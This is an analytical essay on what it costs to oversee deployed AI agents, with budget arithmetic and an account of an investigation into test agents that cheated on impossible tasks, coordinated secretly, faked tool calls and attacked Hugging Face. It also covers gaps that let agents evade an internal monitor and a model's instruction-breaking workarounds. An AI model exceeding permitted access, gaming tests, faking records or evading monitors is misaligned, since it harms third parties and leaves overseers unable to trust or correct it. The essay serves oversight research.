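# How the Cost of Asking Questions Limits Human Oversight of Deployed AI

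## What it means to question an AI system, and what makes up the price

A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, either by customers or inside the company that built it, rather than one that has run only in tests. Human oversight of such a system means finding out what it does and acting on the findings. Nobody can do this just by watching. An AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, can produce more text in one run than a person could read in a month, and a large company may have thousands of agents running at once. So overseers ask questions by searching stored records, trying the system on new inputs, or writing to its makers. Each query has a price, meaning everything the overseer spends to get and check an answer, and the price limits how many queries an overseer can make.

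### What an AI system leaves behind

The basic record is the transcript, which contains the stored inputs, outputs and actions of one run, along with the model's written reasoning if the company keeps it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list other records. The software that passes text between the model and its tools has its own logs. Tool records show what the agent requested, what came back, which errors occurred, and the state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The developer holds design documents and a log of changes between versions. User complaints are another source, and a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's identifier so that staff can find the matching log.

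Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that records like these make an agent's work easier to audit than the same work done by a person, and that companies can monitor agents continuously in a way few human employees would accept. That seems right, but written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, as Ezell and colleagues note, and companies also delete records. In 2025, Anthropic by default kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage rules, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of no storage at all.

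Some evidence barely lasts long enough to save. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) include in this class the chip memory that holds a model's internal state and the full text that the software assembles for the model at each step. They advise collecting the most short-lived evidence within reach first. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act will partly address this problem by requiring high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the category of system.

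Questioning AI agents can involve a large volume of records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents on an internal cybersecurity test found a way to message one another and together hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The nonprofit evaluator METR sent people in to examine the records, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens each. A token is about three quarters of an English word, and companies measure and bill AI use in tokens. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, none gave times for individual actions, and roughly 7% contained tool calls that the agents had faked. These agents were being tested, not deployed, but deployed agents leave the same kinds of record.

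### Who asks, and when

Jacob Steinhardt writes in *Building technology to drive AI governance* that developers want to know whether their systems behave as intended, and customers want assurance. Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems. Regulators and outside evaluators such as METR ask questions too. How hard it is to get an answer depends heavily on who is asking. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial advice firm uses another company's AI agent. Over several weeks, the agent steers clients toward a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can go through its logs, prompts and tool records but cannot look inside the model. The model's maker can look inside it and test whether someone tampered with the training data. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to probe the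 system and infer the cause, with much less confidence in the result.

Questions of this sort usually come after the event, which distinguishes them from control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for operational measures that act in advance or in real time to prevent failures, such as a sandbox that shuts an agent off from the internet or a person who must approve each payment. It uses "oversight" for work done after the fact or at the level of policy to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid the next one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), however, counts real-time intervention as oversight, for example when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a patient, and adds slower layers in which developers watch for drift and compliance officers enforce rules.

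The disagreement is largely about words, but it affects cost. Control requires either limits set in advance or a person present when the decision is made. An overseer who works afterwards can choose which records to open and how many, so the price of a query most directly affects oversight in the narrower sense of review after the fact. Monitoring is the routine checking of a system's activity as it happens or soon after. It falls between control and review, since an alert sometimes comes early enough to stop an action. An audit is a deliberate examination, after the fact or at intervals, of whether a system or company did what it should. Auditors who cannot read everything use audit sampling, which means examining some records to draw a conclusion about all of them.

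A review after the fact may come too late to prevent harm. Sometimes people can reverse the harm, as banks do when they catch a fraudulent transfer in time. When they can't, Manheim and Homewood argue, the review can still help by giving managers a reason to reduce risk beforehand, letting people prevent the same failure from recurring, and warning other firms. Both reversing harm and preventing it in future depend on the overseer being able to detect the failure.

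### What happened, what could have happened, and why

Steinhardt sorts overseers' questions into three kinds and pairs each kind with three places to look for answers: the system's behaviour, its internal representations (the numerical activity inside the model as it runs), and its training data. Each of the nine combinations requires different work.

| | Behaviour | Internal representations | Training data |
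|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | Reading transcripts for broken rules | Describing which inputs activate a given part of the model | Finding what the data contain on a topic, such as biosecurity |
| **What could have happened** | Searching for inputs that bring out a bad behaviour | Searching for inputs that produce a given internal state | Searching for extra training examples that would instil a behaviour |
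| **Why it happened** | Changing part of the input and running the system again | Tracing which internal parts led to an output | Tracing which training examples led to a behaviour |

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* gives a simple example of a "what happened" question. It reviewed 6,390 transcripts from safety tests, many of them dozens of pages long, to find where the model had refused a task, where a tool had failed, and what mistakes the model typically made. The records contained all the answers, so the work was in reading them.

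Records alone can't answer questions about what could have happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR published a list of questions for outside investigators. One of them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, is whether the agents would have gone on to behave worse in other circumstances. To answer that, someone has to run the model again in new situations, or have an investigator agent do it. An investigator agent is one type of AI auditor, an AI model that examines the records or behaviour of another AI system. Investigator agents interact with the system they are examining and search for whatever makes it fail.

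Questions about why a model did something are the hardest to answer, and the right response can depend on the answer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines a model that deletes the code that monitors it. A simple filter on destructive commands will be enough if the model was confused, perhaps trying to speed something up, but a model that knowingly went against its users' wishes will find a way round the filter. The post collects ten real cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation.

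It also describes one investigation step by step. The model Kimi K2 Thinking was given a small programming task, but many old errors in the code blocked the final step. In 13% of runs, the model used a workaround instead of fixing the errors, against its instructions. The investigators reasoned that if the amount of work caused this, fewer errors would lead to fewer workarounds, and they did. They also asked the model whether someone else in the same situation should fix the errors. It never advised against fixing them, so an honest misunderstanding seemed unlikely. Then they gave the model a chance to hide its cheating by choosing a narrow review of its work, but it did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating. They concluded that the model was being lazy and found no substantial evidence of misalignment. This conclusion is tentative, because the model might have avoided the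 narrow review only because it recognised the choice as a test.

Work like this depends on being able to replay the event. The investigator needs the saved transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even those may not be enough if the agent used live internet services.

### The parts of the price

Computing is the easiest expense to see because it is billed. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI supplied free. The case also took staff time. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and nine OpenAI researchers made time during a busy period to answer their questions. Steinhardt writes that METR often puts person-months into a single set of evaluations, since people must do the tasks themselves for comparison, run many trials, and read the results to see why an agent failed.

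Access has costs other than money, even when the company is willing to grant it. On its first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of intrusion. METR received the broader set on its third visit, after pointing out that its data were incomplete. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published account. METR says it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing.

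Privacy adds to the cost of questioning an AI system because transcripts contain a lot of private information about other people. Ezell and colleagues suggest using redacted logs for ordinary incident reports and giving fuller logs to investigators who ask. Redaction takes work, and it can remove the detail that would have explained the event. If a customer has an agreement that nothing is stored, the transcript can't be obtained afterwards at any price.

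Questioning an AI system also takes time. According to The Decoder's report on METR's proposal, a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months. In the Hugging Face case, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. While an overseer waits, the failure may continue and retention periods may run out. The maker may also update the model without notice, so a later test would be run on a different system.

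The remaining part of the price is checking the answer. It needs separate treatment because it can vary independently of the cost of getting the answer. Steinhardt argues that most oversight questions take a lot of resources to answer but comparatively few to verify. For example, it is hard to construct a situation in which a coding assistant slips malware into a user's program, but once somebody has done so, they can inspect the malware directly.

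METR had more difficulty. Its staff gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The excerpts made little sense out of context, and the reports were hard to follow. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR says it had to defer substantially to these agents, and that it could not have done the investigation in the time available without them.

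These two accounts are compatible because they concern different sorts of answer. An answer such as "Here is a failure" comes with an example that takes little work to check. No single example can confirm answers such as "there were no other failures", "about 700 agents took part" or "the model did it to save effort". Anyone who wants to check those has to repeat a fair part of the search, which can take nearly as much work as the original.

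The amount of human review a search creates depends on how well it separates real failures from harmless records. Three standard measures describe this. Recall is the share of real failures that the search flags, so a search with low recall misses many of them. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless records that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged records that are real failures, and when it is low, people spend much of their time reviewing false alarms. Where failures are rare, precision can be low even if the false-positive rate is small.

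### How many questions, and which are worth asking

An overseer with a yearly budget *B* can make *N* = *B* / *p* queries a year, where *p* is the average price of a query. Halving the price doubles the number of queries. But *p* is the sum of several parts, so a fall in one part may reduce *p* very little.

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether an agent has been sending customers' data to the wrong people, and has 10,000 transcripts to search. (The figures are invented.) An AI auditor reads them for 10 cents each, which comes to $1,000, and flags 200. A person needs half an hour to check each flagged transcript, at $100 an hour, so checking costs $10,000. Arranging access and removing personal details costs another $4,000. Answering the question costs $15,000 in all, so a budget of $150,000 pays for ten such questions.

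If the price of computing fell by 90%, the AI reading would cost $100 instead of $1,000 and the total would drop to $14,100, but the budget would still cover only ten queries. Even free computing would only lower the total to $14,000. Halving the number of transcripts that people must check, with computing at its old price, would lower the total to $10,000, and the budget would then cover fifteen queries.

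The example assumes that the overseer keeps the money saved. They could instead spend it on a second AI reading of the 200 flagged transcripts. If that reading correctly threw out half of them, cheap computing would have cut the cost of checking. Whether anyone should let the AI auditor discard transcripts depends on how far they can trust it.

Even when an overseer can afford a query, it is worth asking only if the loss it is expected to prevent is larger than its price. That expected saving is the chance that the failure exists, times the chance that the query finds it, times the chance that somebody then acts in time, times the damage avoided. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an agent is leaking data, a 60% chance that the query would reveal the leak, a 50% chance that somebody would then fix it in time, and $2 million in damage to avoid. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $2,000,000,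 or $12,000, so the query is worth asking at $10,000 but not at $14,100 or $15,000.

In practice nobody knows these probabilities well, and the result also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that counts only its own losses will skip questions that a regulator, counting the public's, would want answered. Chan and colleagues draw a related distinction between the capacity for oversight and the oversight an organisation actually achieves, since a company may have the staff and tools for oversight but fail to carry it out because of expense or negligence.

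People who work on AI oversight hold four main views about what limits it. Steinhardt's is that good answers cost too much, and that cheaper tools would make thorough oversight ordinary practice. A second view is that overseers can learn most of what they need from a few well-chosen questions, so which questions they ask matters more than how many. A third is that human attention is the main limit, because people cannot read, check and act on answers as fast as machines can supply them. The fourth is that overseers lack access, because companies hold the records that matter and have no duty to show them, and that only legal power or a binding agreement will change this.

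## What investigations and monitoring cost in 2026

The best-documented cost of reading AI agents' records comes from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without free access to the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents traded messages on a board that some of them had improvised. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, after earlier alerts had failed to end the tests, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day.

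The agents were in an internal test, with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The case therefore shows what it costs to read agents' records, but it is little evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Ordinary records may also be much shorter and so cheaper to read.

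### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. The first six are "what happened" questions, or close to it, and the investigators looked for the answers mostly in stored records.

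The plan was for two days on the premises, but the investigators spent six days there over three visits because they kept finding that they needed more data.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Limit on tokens per minute | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | 40 million | Interviews with about eight researchers, first reading of the records, part of a draft |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million | Decoding shared files, estimating when each action took place, first searches of every transcript |
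| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million | Twelve searches of every transcript, tracing messages to the agents that wrote them |

They also had a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries they pieced together into the 70,000-odd messages and files.

The limits in the table capped how much text the investigators' AI auditors could process each minute, and they mattered because the visits were so short. If the average transcript was 5 million tokens long, the full set would hold 6.5 billion tokens, or nearly 5 billion words. That average is a guess, because METR says only that most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to read the full set. AI auditors working constantly at the first limit could read it once in under three hours, but twelve readings would take more than 32 hours, most of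 a two-day visit. At the final limit, twelve readings would take a little over three hours.

Each of the twelve searches, which METR calls sweeps, looked for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. An AI model read every transcript in sections and listed the entries that seemed relevant, explaining each one and scoring its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-scoring entries and a random selection of the others, consulted some of the transcripts for context, and wrote a report. The people read some of these reports and checked selected passages against the records.

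The investigators put a good deal of work into checking whether the records were complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 of them, and for six more it found an agent that had probably written the message or started the script that sent it. METR estimated that it had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A similar check on the 285 transcripts from the earlier visits had found that they covered roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. Without that check, the investigators might have stopped after the second visit.

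Repairing the records also took time. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing resources to restore the missing timestamps for individual actions. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to come across the current time, for example by requesting the date from its computer, and estimated the times in between. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so that the investigators could test the method. None of this would have been necessary if OpenAI had logged the time of each action. Some of the work in an investigation depends on what a company chose to log long before anything went wrong.

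### About $308 a transcript

Divided by 1,300 transcripts, METR's $400,000 in computing credits comes to about $308 each.

That figure is only a rough guide. The credits also paid for work on the message board, tools to navigate the transcripts, and analyses that the investigators ran on the smaller set and then repeated on the larger one. If all the credits had gone to the twelve sweeps, one sweep of one transcript would have cost about $26, so the actual price was probably lower. OpenAI's cost of supplying the computing may also differ from the credits' face value. Most of all, the price depends on the transcript's length. At the same price per token, a transcript of 50,000 tokens would cost a hundredth as much to read as one of 5 million.

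Staff time on the premises cost much less than the credits. Three people spent six days there, or 18 person-days. METR doesn't publish what these cost, but even at $2,000 a day the total would be $36,000, less than a tenth of the value of the credits. That estimate excludes the time spent writing. The investigators sent OpenAI a first report on 1 August, expanded it after each later visit, and published on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. The estimate also excludes the time of the nine OpenAI researchers who answered questions, and of whoever at OpenAI assembled the data and reviewed the drafts.

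The investigation was held back by a shortage of time and people, not of computing. By the third visit, the investigators had more analysis than they could use. They say they had no time to read and incorporate much of the output from three of the twelve sweeps, which covered large joint projects, team structures and attempts to evade security checks. More credits would have added to the output they couldn't get to.

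The investigators warned that relying on AI auditors could weaken their findings, Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The $400,000 bought a fast answer of lower quality than METR would have liked, and METR calls its answers to the seven questions preliminary.

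A longer investigation would cost more, but it is hard to estimate how much more from this case. The credits averaged about $67,000 for each day on the premises. At that rate, two months of work, or about 40 working days, would use $2.7 million in computing, not counting salaries. A long inquiry at full speed could spend more per day, because the investigators probably used most of the credits on the last visits, when the limits were higher and there was more data. But an inquiry with more time could also spend less on computing per day, by having people do more of the reading or by running fewer, more carefully chosen searches.

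The seven questions also left out much of what an overseer would want to know. The investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Answering the first question would require reading many more records. Answering the others would require experiments, which the investigators could not run on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

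### Checking everything cheaply, and some things carefully

Nobody could spend $308 on every transcript as a matter of routine. A company that wants to monitor all of its agents' activity usually needs at least two stages: a cheap screen that looks at everything, and a more expensive check on whatever the screen flags. The average cost per transcript is then

*C* = *s* + *f* × *d*

where *s* is the price of the screen, *f* is the share of transcripts it flags, and *d* is the price of the deeper check.

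In an example with invented figures, a company's agents produce a million transcripts a day. A screen costs a fifth of a cent per transcript and flags 1% of them for a deeper check, which costs 50 cents each. The average cost per transcript is $0.002 + 0.01 × $0.50, or 0.7 cents, for a total of $7,000 a day. Running the deeper check on every transcript would cost $500,000 a day.

Staff usually have to review the transcripts that the deeper check still flags, which adds a third term to the formula. If the deeper check passes on 100 transcripts a day, at $50 of staff time each, the daily bill rises from $7,000 to $12,000. Staff time would then make up more than 40% of the cost, although staff would review only one transcript in 10,000.

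Screening transcripts first lowers the cost but also reduces recall, because the deeper check covers only the transcripts that the screen flags. Suppose 100 of the million transcripts contain a failure. If the screen flags 80 of these and the deeper check detects 90% of the failures that reach it, the company finds 72 and misses 28. The company could make the screen more sensitive, so that it flags 5% of all transcripts and catches 95 of the 100 failures.

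| | Screen flags 1% | Screen flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Screening a million transcripts | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Deeper checks | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Human review | $5,000 | $11,300 |
| **Total per day** | **$12,000** | **$38,300** |
| Real failures found, out of 100 | 72 | 85 or 86 |

Human review costs more in the right-hand column mainly because the deeper check wrongly flags a small share of harmless transcripts for review, and it now has five times as many to look at. Spending the extra $26,300 a day finds 13 or 14 more failures, at nearly $2,000 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on the damage a typical failure does. It would be well worth it for leaks of customer data, but not for agents skipping a step in a checklist.

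By the same formula, free screening would save the company $2,000 a day in either column. A screen that flagged half as many harmless transcripts, with no loss of recall, would save about $3,200 a day in the left-hand column and about $16,000 in the right-hand one. A more accurate screen can therefore save more than a cheaper one, even if it costs somewhat more to run.

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds, to stop people from getting its chatbot's help with things like chemical and biological weapons. The first version, from early 2025, added about 23% to the computing needed to run the chatbot. A redesigned version that Anthropic described in January 2026 added about 1%. For a chatbot that needs $100 million of computing, the redesign would cut the added cost from $23 million to $1 million.

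The redesign saves a lot of money by working in two stages. The first takes readings from inside the chatbot as it runs, which costs very little because the chatbot has already done most of the computing. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier. If the first stage were free and the second cost as much per exchange as the whole old system, Anthropic could send about 4% of exchanges to the second stage and add only 1% to its bill.

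I would be wrong to expect every kind of monitoring to become this cheap, however.

Anthropic's classifiers screen for a short list of forbidden subjects, which can often be identified from a single exchange. An agent that exceeds its instructions may do so through a series of ordinary-looking actions, which a monitor can recognize as wrong only by comparing them with the user's request, perhaps several million tokens earlier. A cheap screen will probably miss this kind of failure more often than it misses a forbidden subject.

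### What the monitoring covered

A company also has to decide which activity to monitor, and the Hugging Face incident happened where OpenAI's product safeguards did not apply. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. METR did not assess this claim, but thinks the cybersecurity classifiers in OpenAI's products would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

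OpenAI had a reason for leaving those classifiers off, since a test of what a model can do is not much use if classifiers keep stopping it. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts staff, because it would not have affected the test results. Such a monitor would have required computing to run it and staff time to answer its alerts.

OpenAI did have a separate system for monitoring its internal agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, examined that system for three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August. They could see OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They wanted to know what fraction of the agents' activity the system monitored, and whether an agent could disable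 or evade it.

They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that, when they began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This gap was serious because the trouble had started in training. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs were already leaving one another notes in May, two months before the break-in.

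OpenAI says it has since expanded its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest models (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, October 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR it had fixed all the weaknesses that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. Rein and Kaufman examined the system on and before 21 July, so their findings do not show how much the expanded version covers.

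Checking it again would take more staff time. The exercise took two people three weeks, plus the time of the staff they interviewed, and produced a 61-page internal report. A large company whose agents run on many different systems needs an investigation, rather than a look at a dashboard, to find out how much of their activity it monitors.

The answer can also mislead, because failures may not be spread evenly. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' activity with a monitor that has a recall of 80%. The company will catch 72% of failures if they are equally common everywhere, but only 40% if half of them occur in the unmonitored tenth. A company that leaves out its experimental models and training runs might easily be in the second situation, because it has had the least chance to correct bad behaviour there.

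### Cheaper reading, but more to read

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

If the price of reading transcripts fell 13-fold in a year, the computing for METR's investigation would cost about $31,000 instead of $400,000, or $24 a transcript. The investigators' 18 person-days, at the invented rate of $2,000 a day, would then cost $36,000, more than the computing.

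But the records will grow, because companies are running more agents on longer tasks. If the price per token falls 13-fold in a year while the number of tokens grows *g*-fold, the cost of reading everything is multiplied by *g*/13. The table shows the result for several growth rates, which are illustrative and not forecasts.

| Growth in text over one year | Cost of reading everything after one year | Share that the original budget could read after one year | Share after two years |
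|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Down by about 60% | All of it | All of it |
| 13-fold | Unchanged | All of it | All of it |
| 50-fold | Up nearly 4-fold | 26% | 7% |
| 150-fold | Up nearly 12-fold | 9% | Under 1% |

Growth of 13-fold a year is therefore the break-even point. A company would reach it just by running four times as many agents on tasks that produce a little over three times as much text. The effect of a larger bill also depends on who pays it. The company that runs the agents may easily afford a 4-fold increase in its monitoring bill if its spending on the agents has grown as much. An outside overseer with a fixed budget could not cover the increase.

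These sums assume that the overseer reads each token the same number of times every year, and that the price of reading transcripts falls as fast as the price of passing benchmarks. The most doubtful assumption is that a model of fixed ability remains good enough for the job. Epoch's estimate is of how fast the price of last year's performance falls, but METR used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two involved in the attack, and still found its judgement poor. If the agents under investigation keep getting more capable, and only a model of similar ability can follow what they do, overseers will have to keep buying the newest models, whose prices may fall slowly or not at all. If the price per token stayed flat, the cost of reading everything would grow as fast as the amount of text.

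Two-stage monitoring eases this problem, because an old, cheap model may be good enough for the screen even when only the newest will do for the deeper check. In the earlier example, a 13-fold fall in the price of screening would let the company screen 13 million transcripts a day for the same $2,000. But if the screen still flagged 1% of them, 130,000 transcripts a day would go to the deeper check instead of 10,000, which would cost $65,000 if the price of the deeper check had not fallen. The number reaching staff would rise from 100 a day to 1,300. To keep the cost of the deeper checks and staff review where it was, the company would need a screen that flagged fewer than one transcript in a thousand without missing more of the real failures.

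## The view that price is the main limit

Steinhardt proposes lowering bills like these. On this view, developers and customers already want oversight, and companies worry about liability, but good answers cost too much. Steinhardt expects those motives to bring about most of the needed oversight once thorough evaluation is cheap, and so urges engineers who care about AI governance to build tools that would lower its price.

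*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* describes the shortage similarly. A budget may buy too few judgements of what a model did, or the judgements may arrive too late. Slow review also holds up any agent that needs approval for a risky action.

Steinhardt also sees a role for regulation. The EU AI Act already calls for developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, and California's SB 53 has similar provisions. But developers still largely decide how to measure their own systems, so regulators have trouble comparing results or enforcing the rules. Steinhardt thinks voters and politicians are willing to regulate AI but lack measurements good enough to base rules on.

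The price should fall with practice. Under Wright's law, a pattern economists have seen in many industries, each doubling of total output lowers the unit cost by about the same percentage. If that percentage is 20, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold increase in output) cut the cost by 89%. Steinhardt says that Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing transcripts, has followed this pattern, getting cheaper and better as more people used it, but he gives no figures.

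Some demand already exists. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* reports that more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and the investment firm Bridgewater. Most demand in the market, though, is for checks for toxic language, false statements and compliance breaches. Steinhardt concedes that demand for answers to harder questions, such as whether an agent deceives its user over a long task, is only emerging, and he compares the present to the years when solar power needed investment ahead of its market. So even if price is the main limit, someone has to pay for the expensive early stage.

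### What happened when other things became cheap

Steinhardt supports the argument with examples from climate policy, food safety and the COVID-19 pandemic. Law played a part in all the examples below.

| What became cheap or measurable | What it made possible | The part that law played |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of methane leaks | Tracing a large leak to one site | The EU set standards for imported fuel, and the US set rules for operators |
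| Genetic sequencing of bacteria in food | Tracing an outbreak to its source | Agencies used the results for recalls and enforcement |
| Pasteurisation | Safe milk as the cheap default | Governments made it compulsory |
| Laboratory tests of fuel use | Repeatable figures for each car | The US set fuel economy standards that relied on the tests |
| Wind and solar power | Clean electricity that could compete on price | Subsidies paid for much of the early production |

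Milk fits the argument well. Subsidised depots showed that people would buy pasteurised milk, commercial investment then lowered the cost, and compulsory standards followed. A law meets less resistance when dairies can afford to comply with it. Sequencing fits too, but it only identifies the source of an outbreak. Someone still has to take the food off the shelves, and the US Food and Drug Administration had no general power to order food recalls until 2011.

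Solar power is the best example of a lower price leading to wider use, but it is also the example least like oversight. People who buy cheap solar power get the same electricity for less money, while a cheap evaluation may reveal problems that the buyer then has to pay to fix.

Steinhardt also picked these cases because governance followed. A fair test would include technologies that made a problem easy to see but were followed by little action, and methane monitoring has become a partial example. In 2023 the UN launched a system that sends governments free satellite alerts about methane leaks, as IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* explains. By June 2026 it had issued more than 5,000 alerts, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026). Only 13% of alerts lead to any response from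 the governments or companies responsible, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). Steinhardt writes that operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, but this is true of only some operators.

However, Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* reported in October 2025 that the response rate had risen from 1% to 12% in a year, though it had barely changed by the following July. Ten countries respond to at least 80% of their alerts. The UN Environment Programme, which runs the system, estimates that the resulting action has helped the climate as much as removing a year's emissions from almost 24 million petrol cars, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026). New Energy World reports that low response rates in some countries point to technical barriers, so a lack of response doesn't always mean indifference.

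Governments then began to weaken the rules that required anyone to act on methane measurements, even though measurement had become cheap and accurate. In October 2026, President Trump announced at a rally in Texas that the US was ending its methane regulations, days after a satellite had found a large plume coming from wells nearby. *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the EU was preparing to delay its own rules, and that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic cited energy prices and supply. The US Environmental Protection Agency also said it would propose ending its Super Emitter Program, which lets approved outsiders report very large leaks and requires operators to investigate them, according to Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever*.

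An AI developer that reads its own transcripts has chosen to look, so it may act on what it finds more often than a gas company that receives an unrequested alert. But the gas company example shows how much the value of a query depends on what happens afterwards. In the earlier example of an agent that might be leaking data, the query was worth up to $12,000, given a 50% chance that somebody would fix a revealed leak in time. If that chance were only 13%, the query would be worth up to $3,120, and its price would have to fall by about three-quarters to make up for the lower chance of a fix.

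### How a transcript reader lowers the price

Tools like Docent save money by having people read rules and short passages instead of whole transcripts, each of which can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, as *Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes. Transluce's *Rubric Refinement* describes how this worked in Docent's earlier design:

1. A person describes a concern in ordinary words, such as "the agent cheats".
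2. An AI model samples some of the transcripts and drafts a rubric, which is a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript contains the behaviour.
3. The model asks about unclear cases. Does it count as cheating, for example, if the agent copies a solution but says so? The person's answers go into the rubric.
4. An AI judge applies the rubric to every transcript in the collection and reports which ones match.
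5. The person checks some of the verdicts and marks the wrong ones, and the model rewrites the rubric to correct them.

Writing the rubric takes work because people often recognise a behaviour more easily than they can define it. Schwettmann (2025) points out in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that people disagree about what counts as sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). An AI judge also applies the rubric's wording literally, so a loose phrase can produce hundreds of wrong verdicts.

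Transluce now recommends a different process, described in *Analysis Plans*, in which the user's coding agent writes the whole analysis as a short program. Some steps select and count records, and others send each selected transcript to an AI model with fixed instructions. The user can inspect and approve these instructions before the expensive reading starts. Docent also stores each step's results, so a user who changes one part of the analysis doesn't pay to repeat the rest.

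The new design is mainly meant to make results easier to check. Coding agents can already analyse transcripts quickly, but they may misread data or pick examples that support a misleading account. These mistakes don't show in the final report, so a person would have to read through hundreds of lines of logs to find them. With a plan, a person can trace each result to the step that produced it, and the model's claims cite particular items in the records. In the demonstration in Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), the team took about 15 minutes to find cases of cheating in 200 successful runs from a programming benchmark. That is impressively fast, but finding some cases is much easier than establishing how many there are, and the tool's developers chose the demonstration.

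The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a similar open-source tool called Inspect Scout with the company Meridian Labs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for using it. The analyst states the purpose, organises the records, reads some by hand, and narrows the question to signs that a tool can detect. The analyst then builds an automated check called a scanner, compares its results with human judgements, and uses the findings.

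Their worked example began with suspiciously low scores on a cybersecurity test. The team read a few transcripts and found that models were refusing parts of the task. A search for words like "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently, so the team wrote a scanner that used an AI model to sort each transcript into one of four categories. The scanner agreed with the human labels 99% of the time. In the institute's earlier review of 6,390 transcripts, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, however, a text search was enough to show that one model had used a stock refusal in 30% of its attempts.

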